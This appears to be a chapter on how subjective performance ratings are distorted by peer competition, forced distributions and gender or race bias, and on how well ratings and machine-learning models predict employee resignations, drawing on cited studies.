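Meeting the promotion requirements raises an employee's ratings from non-peers by 0.165 and lowers those from peers by 0.328. Huang and colleagues call this pattern "discriminatory generosity" and say that peers denigrate qualified rivals. The claim of denigration is a little strong, because peers rated qualified colleagues only 0.057 points lower than non-peers did on a ten-point scale. Most of the pattern comes from peers rating colleagues generously when they could not yet compete for promotion, and stopping once they could.

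How qualifying affects an employee's average rating depends on who rates her. If a share $s$ of her raters are peers, qualifying changes her average by $0.165 - 0.493s$, which is about zero when a third of them are peers. If 9 of her 18 raters are peers, her average falls by 0.08. Adding more peers would not prevent this drop, because they all have the same reason to mark her down.

Employees also rated themselves generously. If the ranking had been based only on an employee's own ratings of herself and her colleagues, she would on average have ranked 6.5 percentage points higher in her department, or about half a place in a team of nine.

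### Did it change who was promoted?

Huang and colleagues next fitted a logistic regression of promotion on an employee's percentile rank, whether she had met the requirements, and whether she held a professional licence. They estimated that moving up ten percentile points multiplied the odds of promotion by about 1.96 for employees who had not met the requirements and by about 1.51 for those who had.

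They then recalculated each employee's rank, counting only one kind of rater, and put the new rank into the fitted model. The changes in promotion chance below are in percentage points, against an average chance of 55.6%.

| Whose ratings count | Average change in chance of promotion | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Department head only | +1.3 | 10.6 |
| Peers only | +0.8 | 15.7 |
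| Non-peers only | +0.03 | 6.8 |
| Each employee's own | +4.0 | 14.0 |

Dropping the peer ratings and using only ratings from non-peers would have given 25% of employees a better chance of promotion and 27% a worse one, with no change for the rest. The average chance barely changes, but it would hardly change under any reshuffle of the ranking, because whenever one person moves up, someone else moves down.

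Removing peer ratings in the simulation did not particularly help qualified employees, though it should have if those ratings had been denying them promotions. The correlation between having qualified and gaining from the removal was −0.061, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and in the opposite direction to the one expected. The likely reason is that peers had little influence on the overall average rating at this firm, which correlated .982 with the average from non-peers. The study is therefore decent evidence that colleagues shade their ratings, but weak evidence that this determined who was promoted. Shading could matter much more at a firm where most raters are peers. Huang and colleagues present the simulation as exploratory, and it assumes that the firm would have kept promoting people by the same formula.

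### What else could produce the pattern?

A negative $\beta_3$ could have causes other than competition. Senior colleagues count as non-peers, and they may raise the score of someone they hope to promote once she becomes eligible, much as the MBA students did. That would explain the 0.165, but not the fall among peers.

Her work may also change. An employee with more project experience might spend more time with clients and senior staff and less time helping people at her own level, and her peers would then be right to rate her lower. Or her peers may change. Tenure is one of the requirements, so people tend to qualify after some time at a level. By then the firm may have promoted the friends who started with her, so that they no longer count as peers and newer colleagues rate her instead. The regression has a baseline for each rated employee but not for each rater, so it can't rule this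 out.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Because the firm ranked people against others at their level, a purely selfish rater would mark down every peer, including unqualified ones who might push her out of the top half. Huang and colleagues suggest that generosity toward unqualified peers may hide the low ratings given to real rivals. A sharper test would check whether the pattern is stronger among raters who were competing for promotion.

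Huang and colleagues also point out that department heads' ratings correlated less with peers' ratings (.520) than with non-peers' (.827). This adds little evidence, because an average of a few peers' ratings is noisier than an average of many non-peers' ratings and would correlate less with any other measure.

Experiments help here because researchers can measure the work independently of the ratings. In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students in groups of eight spent half an hour addressing and stuffing envelopes. They then counted one another's envelopes and rated their quality, as did a US Postal Service letter carrier who had no stake in the result. When the highest producer won $25 and the students' assessments helped decide the winner, they credited each other with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did.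 When everyone earned a piece rate and nothing was at stake in the ratings, they were slightly generous.

Strategy explained only part of this. In sessions with the $25 prize where only the supervisor's assessment counted, students still marked their rivals down by almost one envelope, although they had nothing to gain. From this uncertain estimate (p = 0.09), Carpenter and colleagues attribute 47% of the under-rating to an emotional reaction to competition and the rest to strategy. Some of what looks strategic at the Chinese firm may also be rivalry.

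The $25 prize raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per person when only the supervisor's judgement counted. When colleagues' judgements counted too, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to below the piece-rate level, as students who expected unfair ratings put in less effort.

Larger prizes increase this distortion, and not only among students. In *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, Dugar and Kamei (2025) ran contests among professional vegetable packers in West Bengal. They kept the total prize money fixed and varied how unequally it was split. When the packers assessed each other, they misreported rivals' quantities and, especially, quality far more as the pay gap widened. Most packers preferred the contest with more equal pay under peer assessment, but nearly all chose the wider gap when an impartial expert did the assessing, so they did not object to competition itself.

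### Forced distributions

Some employers respond to leniency with a forced distribution, a rule that fixes what share of employees may receive each rating. Under Welch, General Electric required each supervisor to name the top 20% and the bottom 10% of the team every year. The rule prevents inflated averages and bunched scores, but it does not make supervisors better at telling who belongs at the top.

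In a second version of the sevens experiment, Berger required supervisors to give one worker a 1 or 2, one a 3, and one a 4 or 5. Supervisors remained as lenient as the rule allowed, strongly preferring 1 to 2 and 4 to 5, but the grades now followed performance, and output rose. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, the published version by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), reports a gain of about 6% to 12%. This is partly because, under free grading, workers who got a 1 without being the best in their group produced less in the next round than similar workers who got a 2 or a 3.

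The gain depended on what the workers were used to. Groups that started with eight rounds of free grading worked harder for two rounds after the rule came in, then fell below the groups that kept free grading. The gain also depended on workers working alone. In another version of the experiment, each worker could freeze a colleague's screen for 20 seconds by giving up three seconds of her own time. Under the forced distribution, workers did this about eight times per group per round, twice as often as under free grading, and group output was 33 points instead of about 51.

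Sabotage of this kind lowers a worker's actual output as well as her rating. If her screen kept freezing and her supervisor gives her a low score, the score is an accurate record of her output, so an analyst who compared the two would find nothing wrong. Harbring and Irlenbusch, in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), also found more sabotage when the pay gap between winners and losers was wider, and less when the instructions used the word "sabotage".

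Workers can hurt each other less openly by not helping. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021), in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, found that a forced distribution made people faster at sorting cards when they worked alone but slower when they worked in a team. In another experiment, each team member had different information useful for a prediction and could share it in a chatroom hidden from the supervisor. Under the forced distribution, people shared less of this information and predicted less accurately, though they made just as much small talk. Pull and Glökler (2020) gave a similar warning about cooperation based on a field study.

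A forced distribution does not stop favouritism either, because the supervisor still chooses who gets each rating. *The Role of Supervisor Incentives* (2020), from California State University, Long Beach, summarises a study of subjective ratings under a forced distribution at a large car dealership in Taiwan. Supervisors rated employees higher the longer they had worked together, and tended to rate them lower the further apart they were in age.

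The first result can be explained without bias, because a supervisor learns more about someone over the years and weak performers may leave. The age result is harder to explain that way, and the American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* suggests that supervisors may favour people who resemble them. Yet among employees with the same objective performance, those with higher subjective ratings were promoted more often and performed better later. The promotions prove little if the same supervisors helped decide them. The later performance is better evidence that these supervisors, even if they had favourites, knew something about their staff that the objective measures did not capture.

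## Gender and race differences in ratings

When women's ratings average lower than men's, or Black employees' ratings lower than white employees', supervisors may be favouring people like themselves. The groups' work may also have differed that year, perhaps because one group got better assignments. The gap is a sum:

$$\text{gap in average ratings} = \text{gap in average performance} + \text{group bias}$$

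Group bias is the part of the gap between two groups' average ratings that a difference in performance does not explain. Anyone with the personnel files can calculate the gap, but the performance difference and the bias are both unknown. Equal average ratings don't prove fairness either. If a firm promotes only those women who are better than the men it promotes, the women at each level will be the stronger group, and equal ratings will underrate them.

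Researchers usually report gender and race gaps in ratings as $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. At Ruth Adler's insurer, where the standard deviation is 0.4, a $d$ of 0.25 would be a gap of 0.1 points.

### Separating bias from real differences

Some researchers compare ratings with output that can be measured without anyone's judgment, such as sales. If two groups sell the same amount and one gets lower ratings, bias is a likely explanation. But sales also depend on who is assigned the good customers. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, studied how a financial institution assigned tasks within teams. They found that male supervisors favoured male bankers and that women benefited from having female supervisors. Women thought they were at a disadvantage in task assignment, though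 they wanted the roles as much as men did. If assignments are unfair, a rating that matches output perfectly will reflect that unfairness.

Experimenters can avoid this by giving evaluators the same file on an invented employee under either a man's or a woman's name, so that only the name can explain a difference in the evaluations. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) describes a similar experiment by Player and colleagues with job applicants, in which participants forecast greater leadership potential for men than for women with otherwise identical CVs. The weakness of such experiments is that participants judge a stranger on paper, while a supervisor has watched someone work for a year.

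An outcome test instead compares ratings with later performance. Suppose the insurer gives the same potential rating to 100 women and 100 men. If the rating means the same for both groups, they should perform about equally well the following year. If the women perform better, their ratings were probably too low.

Ratings are noisy, so the best estimate of a person's performance lies between her rating and her group's average. If women perform better on average, women with a given rating will tend to do better the next year than men with the same rating, even if every rater is impartial.

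Averages can also mislead researchers who are testing whether a firm promotes men and women by the same standard. If a firm applies one standard to everybody but happens to employ a few outstanding men, the men it promotes will do better on average than the women. Researchers have to compare the men and women who only just met the standard.

### Black and white employees

*A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006) is the largest of the older meta-analyses. It combined 572 estimates from 97 American studies, with a total sample of 109,974, and found an average $d$ of 0.27 in favour of white employees. If ratings are normally distributed, a gap of that size means the average white employee is rated higher than about 61% of Black employees. The gap varied widely, and in most settings it fell between −0.17 (in favour of Black employees) and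 0.71.

| Measure | Estimates | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All subjective measures | 510 | 0.28 |
| All objective measures | 62 | 0.22 |
| Job knowledge tests | 9 | 0.53 |
| Work samples (tests that simulate the job) | 23 | 0.42 |
| Ratings of overall performance | 302 | 0.35 |
| Helping and other work beyond assigned duties | 31 | 0.13 |
| Social skills and personality | 60 | 0.07 |
| Dismissals | 6 | −0.30 |

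The negative figure in the last row means that employers dismissed Black employees less often, though it comes from only six estimates.

The gap also appears in objective measures, which don't depend on anyone's judgement, and this suggests that supervisors' prejudice doesn't produce all of it. The small difference between subjective and objective measures comes from about a third of the total sample, taken from the US Department of Labor's studies of an aptitude test. Without that third, the gap is 0.21 on both kinds of measure. However, ratings are noisier than objective measures, and noise shrinks $d$. When McKay and McDaniel corrected for this with assumed reliabilities, the full-sample gap was 0.40 for subjective measures and 0.27 for objective ones.

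Other meta-analyses differ on which kind of measure shows the larger gap. In *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman (1986) used 53 samples that had both kinds of measure for the same employees, and found nearly the same gap in objective measures (0.21) and subjective ones (0.20). Chung-Yan and Cronshaw found a much larger gap in subjective measures (0.30 against 0.12). In *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003) found larger gaps in objective measures for several types of measure. For job knowledge, the gap was 0.55 on objective tests and 0.15 in ratings.

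McKay and McDaniel discuss several explanations for the racial gap but call the discussion largely speculative. They give most weight to differences in cognitive test scores, because the gap was larger on measures that correlate more strongly with those scores. Waldman and Avolio had earlier found that the racial gap in ratings largely disappeared after they controlled for cognitive ability, education and experience. Neither result explains why the groups differ in test scores, education or experience. Unequal schooling or a history of worse jobs could be part of the reason.

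Unequal opportunity at work could also lower objective results. Some of the studies covered police departments that had assigned Black and white officers to areas with different crime rates. An officer's arrest count depends partly on where the department sent him, so an objective measure can't show whether the department treated him fairly.

The best evidence for rating bias comes from comparing raters of different races. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that white raters favoured white employees by about 0.37 standard deviations and Black raters favoured Black employees by about 0.45. If both groups had rated the same people doing the same work, differences in actual performance could not explain both results. But the figures come from 74 studies with white raters and only 14 with Black raters, and they combine laboratory and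 workplace studies. In workplaces, differences by race were more likely where Black employees made up a small share of the staff.

Supervisors may also inflate Black employees' ratings because they fear a discrimination claim. McKay and McDaniel found hints of bias in both directions. On single-item work samples, the gap against Black employees was larger when somebody judged the result (0.52) than when nobody did (0.39). On single-item measures of absence and lateness, the gap was 0.11 in objective records and about zero in ratings. Some of these comparisons used very few samples.

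Ratings can also be more informative about one group than another. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, which pooled correlations from 25 studies, reports that supervisors' ratings correlated more strongly with measures of work performance for Black employees than for white employees. A one-point difference in ratings would then be better evidence of a difference in work between two Black employees than between two white employees.

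All of these meta-analyses are at least twenty years old, and many of the ratings in them are much older. The later meta-analyses found smaller gaps than Kraiger and Ford did, so 0.27 is a poor estimate of the gap in any particular firm today.

### Higher performance, lower potential

The average gender gap in performance ratings is close to zero. In a meta-analysis of 93 samples and 95,882 people, Joshi and colleagues found a gap of 0.04 in favour of men. Ratings of people's potential in a more senior job can show a different pattern.

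Benson, Li and Shue (2025), in *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees of a large American retail chain from 2011 to 2015. Supervisors scored each employee's performance and potential from 1 to 3 on a nine-box grid. The ratings could change in a calibration meeting, and the chain did not show them to employees.

Women's performance ratings were 0.034 higher than men's on average, and their potential ratings were 0.083 lower, according to the *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025). That is roughly as if supervisors had moved three women in every hundred up a level on performance and eight down a level on potential. The consequences are clearest among the people with the top performance rating:

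| Top performers, by potential rating | Share of all men | Share of all women | Men promoted per year | Women promoted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low potential | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Medium potential | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| High potential | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |

Women were a third more likely than men to be in the top row, among excellent workers whom the chain rarely promoted. The chain promoted 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women a year, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Benson and colleagues calculated that about half of this gap, 0.9 points, arose because fewer women held the potential ratings that lead to promotion. If only performance ratings had differed, women would have been promoted at a slightly higher rate than men.

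Women's later performance suggests that their lower potential ratings did not reflect lower potential. A year after being rated, women had performance ratings 0.033 higher than those of men who had started with the same performance and potential ratings. That difference is more than a third of the 0.091 gap between employees rated as having medium potential and those rated as having low potential. Supervisors nevertheless rated these women's potential lower again, by 0.048.

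Noise in the performance ratings could account for much of the 0.033 difference. People whose ratings differed by one level in one year differed by only about 0.4 of a level the next, on average. If the women really were 0.034 better on average, impartial but noisy raters would leave them about $(1 - 0.4) \times 0.034 = 0.02$ ahead of men with the same performance rating. But noise cannot explain why the women got lower forecasts when their performance ratings were higher both before and after.

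Women did not leave more often than men. Among employees with the most common pair of ratings, medium performance and low potential, women's annual departure rate was 2.6 percentage points lower than men's. Weak performers of both sexes left most often, and the pattern was slightly stronger among men. This matters because Benson and colleagues can compare later performance only for people who stayed, so the result would be misleading if the best men had left. Women took leaves of absence more often, according to the 2022 draft, but their extra leave came to about 0.05 months a year. Supervisors would have had to expect about four extra months to justify the gap in potential ratings.

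A more serious objection is that the later outcome is also a rating. If supervisors overrate women's performance every year, women will seem to outperform their forecasts every year. Benson and colleagues had sales figures as well as ratings for 1,062 employees. The women sold about 10% more relative to their targets, so their higher performance ratings look deserved, yet their potential ratings were 0.116 lower than the men's. This is good evidence for sales staff, but supervisors may not have rated accountants or software developers at headquarters equally well.

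In the 2022 draft, women whom the chain had promoted also outperformed promoted men with the same earlier ratings. This matters because a potential rating may not be meant to forecast next year's performance in the same job. According to the draft, a supervisor might be thinking about who could run the company in twenty years, which five years of data can't test.

To find people who only just got promoted, Benson and colleagues used the fact that some years had more openings than others. They measured how often the chain promoted people with the same job title in the same year at its other locations. Someone who gets promoted when that rate is high, but wouldn't have been when it was low, is close to the threshold for promotion.

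Among these marginal cases, women's later performance was 0.034 and men's was −0.018, adjusted for job title and year. Benson and colleagues conclude that the chain held women to a higher standard. The evidence is weaker here than for the full sample. If the two groups are independent, the difference of 0.052 has a standard error of about 0.034, so it could easily be due to chance.

Benson and colleagues suggest that women's potential ratings were lower because of strategic retention and stereotyping. Strategic retention, described earlier, is when a supervisor raises a rating to keep someone. In the 2022 draft, men were 32% more likely than usual to leave after a colleague was promoted instead of them, and women were 12% more likely. Supervisors also rated each employee's risk of leaving, and employees they considered high-risk had potential ratings 0.26 higher than those they considered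 low-risk. But accounting for the risk rating shrank the gap between women and men by only 14%, so retention probably explains a small part of it.

The evidence for stereotyping is indirect. The gap in potential ratings was larger in counties where women held fewer management jobs and earned less relative to men. Potential is also poorly defined, so a supervisor's idea of what a leader looks like can affect the rating. Li, interviewed for Somers's *Women are less likely than men to be promoted*, described such scores as "the number that you attach to the 'vibe' that someone gives."

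Some women may have turned down promotions, particularly when the new job meant moving. In the 2022 draft, women were 62% less likely than men to be promoted to a job in another state, and potential ratings explain only 12% of that gap. But nine in ten promotions were within the same state, and women were 10% less likely than men to get one of these. Potential ratings explain 77% of that difference.

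Potential ratings help to predict performance, so discarding them would lose useful information. In a simulation in the draft, ignoring both gender and potential ratings cut the promotion gap from 1.7 points to 0.6, but lowered the expected performance of the people promoted. Raising the potential ratings of top-performing women by one level closed the gap and improved expected performance. The draft notes that supervisors could undermine such a rule by giving women lower ratings in advance.

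### A European company with smaller gaps

Kordsmeyer, Godehardt and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions*, analysed the 2021 ratings of 20,199 employees at a wholesale company that operates in more than 30 European and Asian countries. Men received higher potential ratings than women ($d$ = 0.22), as at the American retailer. Their performance ratings were also higher, but by a negligible amount ($d$ = 0.05), whereas at the retailer women had the higher performance ratings.

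Neither gap remained statistically significant once Kordsmeyer and colleagues allowed for differences between the company's 43 subcompanies, which suggests that much of the gap in the pooled data came from where men and women worked. If men are more common in subcompanies where supervisors rate everyone generously, their average rating will be higher even if no supervisor favors men. In some of the adjusted models, women were rated slightly higher than men in departments with fewer men. Kordsmeyer and colleagues did not compare the ratings with later performance, so they cannot say whether the remaining differences were fair.

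Assigning women to female managers would not clearly have raised their ratings. On a three-point scale, male managers gave men an average of 1.67 for potential and women 1.52, while female managers gave men 1.57 and women 1.48. The gender gap was smaller under female managers, but they also rated women lower than male managers did. Benson and colleagues found both patterns at the retailer.

### Unequal rewards for equal ratings

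Bias can also enter after the rating, when a company sets raises. *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (Castilla, 2008) compares the pay of employees with equal evaluation scores, using personnel records from a large American service company. The records covered 8,898 support staff, according to Workforce. Women and minorities received smaller raises than white men with the same ratings, even when they had the same job, supervisor and starting salary.

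The company had separated performance evaluations from pay decisions, so Castilla could study the pay decisions alone. He calls bias at this step performance-reward bias. As he explained in SHRM's *Can Merit Based Rewards Increase Gender Race Bias*, an employer could measure merit fairly and still introduce bias when turning the scores into pay and promotions. Equal scores do not prove equal work, since a score of 4 can cover a range of performance. But if supervisors had also rated women and minorities more harshly for the same work, those with a 4 would have deserved larger raises than white men with a 4, and the true disparity would be greater than the measured one.

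In three experiments reported in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard asked 445 participants with managerial experience to read employee profiles and recommend bonuses, promotions and dismissals. They varied the employee's gender and whether the company's stated values emphasised merit. When the values emphasised merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally performing woman, according to Government Executive's *The False Promise of Meritocracy* (2015).

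Evidence on promotions is mixed. Benson and colleagues found that women's annual promotion rate at the American retailer was still about 0.95 percentage points lower than that of men with the same performance and potential ratings. That could reflect bias in the promotion decision, but also women declining jobs that required a move. At the European wholesaler, Kordsmeyer and colleagues found no significant gender difference in promotion after controlling for either rating, and the ratings predicted promotion about equally well for women and men. Only 828 people in that sample were promoted, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

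If an analyst predicts raises or promotions, bias at this second step is part of the outcome the model is trained to predict. Correcting the ratings would not remove that bias, and a model whose features also include gender or a close proxy could learn to reproduce the bias.

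## Predicting who will quit

Voluntary turnover is a cleaner label than a raise or a promotion because the employee makes the decision. The rating is then only a feature, and researchers were studying how much it helps predict turnover long before anyone used machine learning to do so.

### Do poor performers leave?

Poor performers are more likely to quit on average, but the link is weak. Four meta-analyses published between 1987 and 2000 put the correlation between performance and voluntary turnover between −.17 and −.31. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (McEvoy and Cascio, 1987) found a correlation of −.28 across 24 studies and 7,717 people. *Another Look at The Relationship Between Performance and Voluntary Turnover* (Williams and Livingstone, 1994) pooled 55 studies with 15,138 people and found the strongest correlation, −.31.

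The higher figures include statistical corrections, which can allow for unreliable ratings and for the small share of people who quit. Without them, Williams and Livingstone's correlation is −.16. An analyst has to use the ratings in the personnel file, including their errors, so the uncorrected figures of −.16 to −.24 better indicate how much ratings could improve a model's predictions.

McEvoy and Cascio saw some signs that the correlation between performance and turnover depended on unemployment and the time between measurements. Williams and Livingstone, with more than twice as many studies, found that neither mattered, but they found a stronger correlation where rewards depended on performance. That makes sense, since poor performers in such firms give up less by leaving than good performers do.

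### High performers and their pay

*Voluntary Turnover and Job Performance* (Trevor, Gerhart and Boudreau, 1997) followed 5,143 salaried employees hired between 1983 and 1988 by a single firm tied to the petroleum industry. By January 1990, 1,188 of them had resigned and another 320 had left involuntarily. The correlation between average rating and quitting was −.20, which means that the people who quit had averaged about 0.3 points lower than everyone else on the firm's five-point scale. A correlation describes a straight line, though, and the true relationship may be curved.

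Trevor and colleagues then grouped employees by average rating and compared their quit rates, controlling for pay growth, promotions, salary, age and marital status. The table shows their coefficients as multiples and percentages.

| Average rating | Employees | Quit rate compared with people rated 3 | Change in quit rate per extra $1,000 of yearly pay growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 4.8 times | −23% |
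| 1.5 | 97 | 1.3 times | −25% |
| 2.0 | 1,171 | 1.8 times | −37% |
| 2.5 | 1,090 | 0.8 times | −46% |
| 3.0 | 1,667 | 1 | −59% |
| 3.5 | 672 | 0.7 times | −49% |
| 4.0 | 317 | 1.1 times | −55% |
| 4.5 | 46 | 1.0 times | −69% |
| 5.0 | 23 | 5.5 times | −71% |

Quit rates form a rough U when plotted against performance, with the worst and best performers quitting most often. The management scholar Ellen Jackofsky predicted this pattern in 1984. Poor performers may leave because they expect to be dismissed, and the best performers leave because other employers want them. Pay growth affected quitting most among the best performers.

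The right-hand side of the U needs careful interpretation because it depends on just 23 people. It also compares employees whose pay grew equally, whereas the firm usually gave top-rated people larger raises. When the typical pay growth for each rating is put into Trevor and colleagues' model, people rated 5 quit at roughly the same rate as people rated 3, while those rated 1 remain far more likely to quit. So the high performers at risk were mainly those whose pay had not kept up with their performance. The firm's raises made such a gap more likely, because pay grew 2.5 times faster per rating point between 1 and 2.5 than between 2.5 and 5.

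Other evidence for the U is mixed. Williams and Livingstone found support for it, but Trevor and colleagues point out that this came from eight estimates in four studies. A study of 142 nurses found no relationship of any shape, and a study of 93 human services supervisors found that better performers were more likely to quit.

Among employees with equal pay growth, those who averaged one more promotion a year were about 50% more likely to quit at any given time. This effect was concentrated among weaker performers. Trevor and colleagues suggest that a promotion on a CV impresses other employers, particularly when the applicant has few other achievements.

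Ratings alone leave out much of what predicts quitting. Employees with the same score of 5 can have a low or high risk of quitting, depending on how their employer responded to the score.

### Ratings predict intentions better than output does

Researchers have also asked employees whether they intend to quit. Across 65 studies with 17,918 people, this intention correlated −.16 with supervisors' ratings and −.14 with self-ratings, but only −.02 with objective measures of performance. If working badly made people want to leave, the correlation with objective measures should presumably be stronger.

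One possible reason is that the rating itself changes how people feel about the job. A low score can cost someone a raise and sour relations with the supervisor, even if the score was wrong. Supervisors may also mark down people who seem to have lost interest, even before their output falls. Favouritism would produce the same pattern, since an employee who is out of favour gets low ratings and also has a reason to leave. The objective measures may also be poor. Sales in one quarter depend partly on luck and cover only part of most jobs, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The correlations alone cannot separate these explanations.

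Poor performers were more likely to quit even after researchers accounted for job satisfaction and stated intentions to quit, which suggests that some of them quit without having planned to. Good performers were slightly more likely to intend to quit than equally satisfied colleagues who performed worse, as one would expect if good performers had better prospects elsewhere.

### From a correlation to a model

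To predict resignations from performance ratings, the analyst first chooses the prediction window, the period in which a resignation counts. Ruth Adler's employer used twelve months. A three-month window would make each warning more urgent, but fewer people quit in three months, so the model would have fewer resignations to learn from.

Dismissals complicate the label. Suppose the insurer dismissed one of Ruth's colleagues five months into the window. If the analyst labels her 1, the model also learns to predict dismissals, which ratings tracked more closely than quits in the six-firm study. If the analyst labels her 0, the model treats her as someone who chose to stay for a year. Survival analysis avoids both errors. It models the rate at which people quit at each length of service $t$:

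$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the rate for a baseline employee, and the features $x_1, x_2, \dots$ raise or lower it. The calculation counts the dismissed colleague as not having quit until she leaves, and excludes her after that. Trevor and colleagues used this method, but it still cannot identify people who resigned because they were about to be dismissed.

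Logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so a higher rating must either always raise the predicted risk of quitting or always lower it. The analyst must add the square of the rating, or a separate feature for each rating level, to capture a U-shaped relationship in which the lowest-rated and highest-rated employees are the most likely to quit. The analyst must also add the product of rating and pay growth to capture that pay growth matters more for high performers.

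A decision tree can find such patterns without the analyst specifying them in advance. It splits the employees by one feature at a time, for instance into those rated above and below 4, then the high group by the size of their last raise. A single tree is crude and easily fits coincidences, so a random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown from a random sample of the rows and features. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Both methods often predict better than a single tree, but nobody can tell from reading hundreds of trees why Ruth got her score.

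### When few people quit

Most employees do not quit in any given year, so predictions of who will quit are less reliable than their accuracy suggests. For *Predicting employee attrition and explaining its determinants*, Manafi Varkiani, Pattarin and colleagues (2025) obtained records on 5,767 employees of a large Italian financial company, 309 of whom had resigned. A model that predicted no resignations would therefore be 94.6% accurate.

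More informative measures look at leavers separately. Recall is the share of actual leavers whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who actually leave. Suppose a model catches 70% of leavers and wrongly flags 10% of stayers, which sounds respectable. Applied to the Italian numbers, these assumed rates give:

| | Resigned | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 216 | 546 | 762 |
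| Not flagged | 93 | 4,912 | 5,005 |
| Total | 309 | 5,458 | 5,767 |

Only 216 of the 762 flagged people, or 28%, resign. In general, if a share $\pi$ of employees leave, and the model flags a share $s$ of leavers and a share $f$ of stayers,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Stayers outnumber leavers by almost 18 to one here, so wrongly flagging even a small share of stayers produces more flags than correctly flagging a large share of leavers. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% would raise precision to only 44%. Even without that improvement, a flagged employee is about five times as likely to resign as the average employee, which may justify a conversation about workload, but a manager who treats everyone flagged as disloyal will be wrong about most of them.

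Recall and precision both depend on the cut-off, the predicted risk above which the model flags someone as likely to quit. A lower cut-off flags more leavers but also more stayers. The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen leaver a higher risk than a randomly chosen stayer, so guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. Because AUC also does not depend on how rare quitting is, a model with a high AUC can still have low precision when few people quit.

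The correlation between ratings and quitting is also smaller when few people quit. If the average ratings of leavers and stayers differ by $d$ standard deviations and a proportion $\pi$ of people quit, the correlation has a size of $d\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$. In Trevor and colleagues' data, $d$ was about 0.48 and 23% of people quit, which gives .20. With the same gap and a quit rate of 5%, it would be .10. This partly explains why the correlations were only −.03 and −.04 in the two firms in the six-firm study that recorded quits separately.

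Analysts often rebalance the training data so that leavers have enough influence on the model. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues used ROSE, a method that generates artificial rows resembling the real ones until the groups of leavers and stayers are closer in size. A model trained this way will overstate everyone's probability of leaving unless the analyst corrects for the rebalancing.

### Two studies of real records

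Manafi Varkiani and colleagues tested several models on a randomly held-out set of employees. Logistic regression reached an AUC of about 85%, and a random forest reached 99.9%. The second figure is hard to trust because the records of people who stayed ran from January 2012 to June 2019, while the resignations dated from 2019 only. If salaries or job titles changed over those years, a model could use them to separate the groups by period. The random split does not remove this problem, since the test data contain the same difference. A random forest is more flexible than logistic regression and could exploit the difference more fully, which may explain much of the gap between their scores.

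Even this model would have raised many false alarms. Its reported accuracy of 94.7% is consistent with the other figures only if it flagged every leaver in the test data and 5.6% of the stayers. At those rates, about half the people it flagged had stayed.

None of the model's 14 features was a performance rating. The closest was a premium that the company paid to employees who reached performance targets, and it was the most important feature. People with larger premiums were less likely to resign, which may have been because good performers tended to stay or because the money persuaded them to. The company also rated employees' potential, but Manafi Varkiani and colleagues dropped that rating because it was missing for most of those who had resigned, possibly because the company deleted it after they left. If so, a model that included the rating could have learned to predict resignation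 from a blank, which would work on old records but fail on current staff, whose ratings had not yet been deleted.

Heidemann, Hülter and Tekieli (2024), in *Machine learning with real-world HR data*, used a design closer to real forecasting. They had 36 months of records on about 20,000 employees of a German federal agency, with one row per employee per month, nearly 680,000 rows. They labelled a row 1 if the employee quit within the next six months, a window they chose to give managers time to respond. Only 0.8% of rows had that label. They trained the models on earlier months and tested them on the last six, July to December 2020.

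| Model | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 54% | 18% |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 85% | 36% | 18% |
| Generalised linear model | 77% | 9% | 23% |
| Single decision tree | 68% | 15% | 23% |

The random forest flagged 3,398 monthly records in the test period, and a resignation followed within six months in 598 of them. This precision of 18% is about 18 times the resignation rate among all test records. The generalised linear model, which for a yes-or-no outcome normally means logistic regression, missed 91% of the records that preceded a resignation. A lower cut-off would have caught more, so its recall overstates its weakness. But its AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, was also ten points lower than the random forest's. Heidemann and colleagues conclude that a simple model cannot capture the complex causes of real resignations, such as a tendency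 for turnover to fall with age among men and rise among women.

This agency was an unusual employer, as its average employee was 49 and had worked there for nearly 23 years. Some correct predictions would also have been of little use. A manager would hardly have needed a model to predict one case that Heidemann and colleagues describe, in which the person was working part-time, was partly in early retirement and had not worked at all in the previous month.

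The German model had 27 features, including pay growth, sick days, commuting distance and results from satisfaction surveys, but again no performance rating. Commuting distance and sick days were among the three most important. Both studies show that an employer can predict resignations to some extent without ratings, but not how much, if at all, ratings would improve the predictions. To find out, researchers would have to fit the same model with and without ratings and compare the predictions on later records.

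Some models cannot use ratings. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (Liu and Ge, 2025) predicts individual departures across many firms from public career profiles, which contain job histories but not supervisors' evaluations. The model also takes into account competing employers and colleagues who have already left. A recruiter could use such a model to find people who may be ready to move, without access to their employers' files.

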